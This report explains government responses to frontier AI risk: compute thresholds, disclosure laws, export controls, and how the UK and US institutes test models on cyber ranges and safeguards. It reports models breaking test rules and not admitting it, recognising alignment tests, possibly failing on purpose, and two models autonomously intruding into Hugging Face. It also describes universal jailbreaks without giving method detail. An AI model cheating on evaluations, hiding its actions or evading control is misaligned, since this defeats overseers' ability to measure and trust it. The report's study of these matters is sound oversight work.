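# Government responses to advanced AI risk: model evaluations, disclosure laws and international summits, and whether they keep pace

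## Frontier models, their risks and what governments can do about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write text and code, answer expert questions and, with the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer by itself. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments have treated the strongest models as a possible cause of disasters as well as commercial products. They have responded mainly by testing models, requiring developers to disclose what they know about the risks, and meeting at international summits to agree on common principles.

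The most capable AI models keep changing, but a legal definition of them has to stay fixed long enough for companies to follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold for the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The US federal government took a different approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.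 A model can therefore meet one government's definition but not another's.

### The risks that governments name

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its declaration singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as risks at the frontier, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that the summit commissioned. SB 53 gives similar concerns a legal form. A "catastrophic risk" under that law is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

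- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The worry about weapons is that a model could give expert advice to someone who lacks the training. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice could finish a weapon. SB 53 excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form, so it covers only the help a model adds.

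The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Yet SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a hacker directs the model step by step would seem to fall outside it. Executive Order 14409 has a different gap, because only cyber capability makes a model "covered", however much the model could help with a pathogen.

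Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they fail to stop it. For years the case for taking this risk seriously rested on theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post (Gao [高], 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

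### Why developers know more than governments

Benifei's complaint points to a wider problem, which is that governments relying on public information see only the finished product and whatever documents the developer chooses to publish. The developer also knows what data went into the model, how it behaved before safeguards were added, which internal tests it failed and what stronger versions remain unreleased. Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well their precautions work.

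Outsiders often cannot establish even how much computation was used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, listed 33 models, most of them released by mid-2025, that it believed had passed 10^25 operations. Where developers had published too little for a direct calculation, its researchers estimated the figure from scores on standard tests, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They gave no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3, and they could not confidently say whether another 22 models were above or below 10^25.

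Some of this secrecy is justified, because test results can contain trade secrets or instructions that an attacker could use. SB 53 lets developers redact material on those grounds if they explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

Governments can narrow the gap by testing models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models that developers let them use, in many cases before release. But a test shows only what the testers manage to elicit, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

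Disclosure laws rely on what developers find out about their own models. They cost the government less than testing and can cover things outside testers do not see, such as how a company uses an unreleased model internally, but their value depends on how well the developer looks for problems. Ziosi and colleagues therefore argue for pairing disclosure with government bodies that can check the claims. Summits help governments share knowledge but do not by themselves oblige companies to disclose anything. They have produced joint declarations, voluntary company commitments and the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments without a testing institute the same summary of the evidence as those with one.

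### Compute thresholds and their arithmetic

Disclosure and testing duties usually apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but keep it as the most suitable criterion for now.

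For many large language models the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is there because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

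Example: a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations

The model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 but only about a quarter of the way to California's, which is 10^26. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 56 trillion tokens.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip at half its peak speed, training the model in the example would take about 15 million chip-hours, or some nine weeks on 10,000 chips.

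Both the EU and California count the computation used for later fine-tuning as well as for the first training run. The EU also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer throws away. But under the EU guidelines, a developer who uses distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, need not count the computation used to train the parent model. A small model can therefore gain much of a very large model's ability and still fall below the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling what a deployed model can do from its original training run.

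Thresholds also miss the computation that a developer or user devotes to running a model after training. Many current models improve their answers by generating long chains of intermediate reasoning, so a model below the threshold could match one above it by using more computation to reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this possibility as a threat to the whole approach, although it accepts that extra computation may stop helping a weak model at some point. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) partly answers this concern by noting that heavy computation makes each answer more expensive, which limits how widely a company could exploit the loophole. It proposes converting unusually high running computation into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none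 that attaches a duty to computation after training.

Another problem with a fixed compute threshold is that, as computing power grows, it captures more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

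The count still works as a first filter, as *Beyond Training* also concludes, provided someone can correct its mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it should not be classified as one. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions.

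### What a government can make a developer do

The weakest arrangement is a voluntary commitment, which a company can refuse to make and can usually break without legal penalty. Under the voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies likely weaknesses: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

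A disclosure duty goes further, because a company breaks the law if it stays silent or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 is the leading American example and has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The developer still decides whether to release a model. A large company must follow its published safety framework, but it writes that framework itself and may revise it.

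A testing duty is a legal requirement to examine a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The EU's AI Act places this duty on developers of systemic-risk models, who must run and document evaluations, including adversarial tests in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Because the developer does the testing, the duty alone does not give the government an independent result. But since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself.

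The strongest measure is the power to block a model's release or withdraw a model already in use. According to Gao, the AI Office can now require a developer to take a model off the EU market. The US government found such a power in export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), barred access by foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

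Agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before its release, according to unnamed people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). If that account is right, the government could test a model and block it, but had no settled rule for how test results should affect the decision to block.

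### What keeping pace means

Whether governments keep pace with AI is really three questions, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another.

The Commission could not impose fines for breaches of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force and a year after those duties began. An amending law that summer postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information within three weeks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench rules that do not work and acting late can leave people exposed to serious harm.

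A rule may not cover all the models and uses that matter. A threshold can miss a distilled model, and a rule that applies at release can miss months in which the developer is already using the model internally. SB 53 covers some of this internal use. It requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

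Incident reports change little unless the office that receives them has experts to read them and the authority to respond. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, and officials may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government.

The table lists the main measures up to early December 2026.

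| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 on AI safety (President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025) | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | First AI safety summit, Bletchley Park | Bengio and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Bengio and colleagues |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Bengio and colleagues |
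| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2 June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 creates voluntary pre-release access | Federal Register |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Axios, The Next Web |
| 2 August 2026 | EU can fine developers of general-purpose models and order withdrawals | Gao |
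| 24 August 2026 | EU AI Office sends its first formal information requests | Mätzler |

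## How government institutes test models and how far the results can be trusted

When AISI or CAISI evaluates a frontier model, its staff usually choose a danger to look for, obtain a suitable version of the model, set it up to perform as well as it can, run it on a series of tasks and score the results. They then report to the developer and often publish a summary. The April 2026 evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate most of these steps. Both models performed much better than earlier ones in cyber tests.

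### Choosing the risk and the version of the model

AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised that work in December 2025, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous work such as software engineering, abilities that could help a model evade human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion. A single evaluation can be much narrower. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (a safety document that accompanies a new model), AISI tested the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards, while CAISI tested its cyber and biological capabilities.

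The version of a model that customers use is a poor subject for a capability test because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. OpenAI therefore gave both institutes two saved versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the version it was about to launch and one that refused less. CAISI's cyber experts tested the near-launch version and used the other one when it refused. AISI can also switch off the separate filters that developers run alongside a model to block dangerous cyber activity. Developers grant this access by agreement, and they often withhold the useful ability to fine-tune the model for the task.

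### Getting the most out of a model

A language model by itself only produces text. In a step called elicitation, testers connect it to software, known as a scaffold, that lets it run commands, use tools and read the results. They also write its instructions and limit how many tokens it may use.

The quality of this work affects the score. In one Trends Report experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model, and its success rate on a practice set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unimproved one needed. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and publish quite different numbers.

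AISI's token caps vary with the purpose of the test. It allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models over several years, up to 50 million on harder exercises and up to 100 million on simulated company networks. The performance of both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was still rising when the testers reached the cap.

### Question sets and laboratory protocols

Question sets are the simplest kind of test. AISI has private sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, most with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best result was about 60% above the expert score, or roughly 61% of the available marks. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best systems scored almost 90% higher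 than the experts.

A model that answers questions well may not be able to plan an experiment that works, so AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders mark each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI then confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible.

Another study measured how much a frontier model helps people without a scientific background write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for participants with the model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

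If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the odds of success would have been 1 to 4. Odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group, not the 94% a reader might assume from "4.7 times".

A feasible written protocol is not enough to produce a weapon. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no figures. It also found that models struggled with the start-to-finish design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering.

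The government results published since then are less detailed. CAISI worked with other US agencies to test whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI's system card reports that CAISI saw no broad increase in this ability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. That comparison measures the change since GPT-5 but doesn't show how dangerous GPT-5 was. The system card also reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found that a late checkpoint of GPT-5.5 beat all of SecureBio's human experts on knowledge tests. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that later fine-tuning could undo the protection.

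### Cyber exercises

Most of AISI's cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technical person without security training to expert tasks that typically require ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, with a margin of error of 15.9 points, so the two models were too close to rank.

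These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished in 1 of 10 attempts. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it would attack industrial equipment.

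A month later these results were out of date. Anthropic had given AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A test result strictly applies only to the version tested, so keeping results current means testing again, which takes more staff time and renewed access from the developer.

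### Safeguard tests

AISI's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers and looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some took much more effort than others. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, the experts jailbroke one model in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

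That improvement did not extend to every model or every kind of misuse. AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards barely correlated with its capability and depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into them. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The six hours are not directly comparable with the seven hours, because biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas.

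Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

### Scoring, reporting and publication

A percentage depends on how the testers count attempts. On expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5's score of 66.7% is its success rate on a single attempt. If the testers allow five attempts and count a task as solved when any one succeeds, the score rises to 90.5%. The second measure suits an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

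1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.667 and k = 5, this gives 99.6%. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the model could not complete a few of the tasks, however many attempts it had, but the margin of error (12.9 points) is too wide to be sure.

Results from ten attempts on a cyber range are even more subject to chance. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. Chance alone could explain why GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones once in ten attempts according to OpenAI's system card, but three times in ten according to AISI's post in May.

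Developers get the findings while they can still act on them. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says they blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had verified, but the public has only the company's account of whether they fixed the weakness AISI found.

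The institutes also publish some results in more detail than others. AISI reports the number of runs and the token caps with its cyber results, but its Trends Report does not name the models. AISI also withholds details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. OpenAI's system card describes CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 in a few sentences and gives no scores, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests or the ones in the Trends Report.

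### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot withdraw the parameters after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match what the strongest closed models can do today.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after its launch and before the planned release of its parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the range once in ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in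 the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never turned one into an attack that runs the attacker's own code, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The assessment was preliminary. The institutes could use only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was running at the time, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's parameters, so other people can now run it on their own machines.

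The table compares results on The Last Ones, all with a cap of 100 million tokens. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model | Result published | Finished the range | Average steps (of 32) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
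| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 of 10 | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |

In the same month, AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by matching an open-weight model to a closed one with similar scores and counting the months between their release dates. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the capture-the-flag tasks, a gap of four months. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of about seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

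AISI acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. It had few ranges to compare. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The closed models used for comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the method cannot predict how long open models will take to catch up with those two. Early evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. It finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it was far behind at developing attacks on real browser software.

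Price matters as well as ability. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which did not get as far.

### Simulated networks and real ones

The Last Ones has deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

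Some sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the tested version lacked, and attackers may take time to make use of a new tool.

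AISI responded by building a harder network. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive research, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines, and AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in.

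GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two Astra models had no human help and found attack paths that AISI had not intended.

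Zero Energy partly answers the objection to the earlier range because it had real security controls, but it still had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The models still had no login details, but they started from a better position than AISI intended. AISI plans to correct this in the next version and to test separate starting points inside and outside the network.

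Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He expects open-weight models to have the same ability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The main drawback of this remedy is that good tests take time to build, and models are quickly learning to solve them. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six on every attempt, even with the low cap of 2.5 million tokens. Once the best models solve every task, a test can no longer measure how much they have improved.

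### Computing budgets and the lower bound

Until recently, giving a model a larger token budget rarely changed its test results because most models soon got stuck, as AISI explained in an earlier 2026 study. Newer models keep making progress as the budget grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of its capture-the-flag tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

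A low token cap affects the longest tasks first. In AISI's cyber tests and in software tasks from the research non-profit METR, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. AISI measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

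If performance is still rising when the testers stop, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and it can perhaps do a good deal more. An institute that reports only the score from a low budget may therefore falsely reassure a government. But on a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because it could not check its answers as it can when it runs code.

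AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how the scores change. It is also trying to find the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

For a government, time limits long test runs more than money does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At the same rates, a run of a billion tokens would cost about $2,300 and take almost nine days. According to Diario TI, AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release. In four days AISI can run many attempts in parallel, but it cannot finish one of a billion tokens.

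### Models that break the rules of a test

A model can look stronger than it is if it breaks a test's rules, whereas budget caps make it look weaker. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks with clear rules. Without being prompted to, all five sometimes tried to get the answer in ways the rules did not allow, such as searching for a published solution or going outside the systems the task covered. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed cases.

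The rates count all attempts to cheat, including those that failed. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results include no successful cheating. When an attempt succeeds, the testers have to decide how to score it.

For example, a model might succeed in 60 of 100 runs but break the rules in 14 of those 60. If the testers count every success, it scores 60%. If they treat the 14 as failures, it scores 46%. If they leave those runs out, it scores 46 out of 86, or 53%. They cannot tell which figure is most accurate, because the model might have succeeded in some of those 14 runs without breaking the rules.

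When asked, the models did not reliably admit to taking forbidden actions, and they described those actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. The Decoder reports that the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87% of its cases.

The institutes check for cheating by reviewing records of what each model did. AISI staff review these records by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and CAISI has built an AI tool that searches its past records. These reviews require skilled people and delay results. AISI warns that faster release schedules may leave outside testers too little time for them. It also notes that rule-breaking significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

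Tighter security has also made AISI's tests less realistic. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations after an incident in its own cyber testing during the summer. By 1 October it had resumed most of its work with live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

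### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found clear written signs that GPT-5.5 suspected an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4. This matters most for tests of conduct, because a model may be behaving well only because it suspects that someone is watching. Breaking into a simulated network is still evidence of ability, even if the model recognises the test. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. To check for that, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about deliberate failure, though a few noticed the test and acted differently. The automated search could catch only what the models wrote down, and AISI's detection methods became less accurate on a more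 complex task.

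## How governments get access to models before release

No law in the United States or Britain requires developers to give the government access to a model before release. The US came closest in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the federal government how they protected the model's parameters and how it had performed in adversarial safety tests, but they did not have to let officials run their own tests.

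President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary evaluations, industry partnerships and agencies' existing powers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Agreements with developers

In August 2024, before the repeal, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the body now called CAISI access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

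CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements with the five companies, which let CAISI evaluate models before public release, test them again afterwards and carry out related research. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. Developers have a reason to cooperate, since government specialists can check for dangers that a company's own staff may lack the clearance to assess.

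By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. NIST published the total without listing the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place early enough to affect a release.

Congress has not established CAISI by law or given it a right to see any model. The commerce secretary can therefore change its task, and a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Chris Fall resigned as director three months after his appointment, according to Capacity.

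AISI is in a similar position. Asked in October 2025 about making pre-deployment testing compulsory, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, in a parliamentary answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The collaboration can be extensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

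This access is also hard to track from outside the government. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied, in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests. Parliament therefore has no routine way to learn that a developer has stopped providing models.

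### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The CAISI agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering stricter oversight, including approval of new models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April, had made officials worry about how easily a model could find weaknesses in important software.

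The order that followed took some negotiation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on the plan, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, but the White House cut this to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

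Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up a system for access to models. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

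The NSA's director decides whether a model gets the designation, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.

A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this, not quite accurately, as 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. But the order sets no minimum for either stage, so a company could also give the government a week of access and then release the model to its partners and the public on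 the same day.

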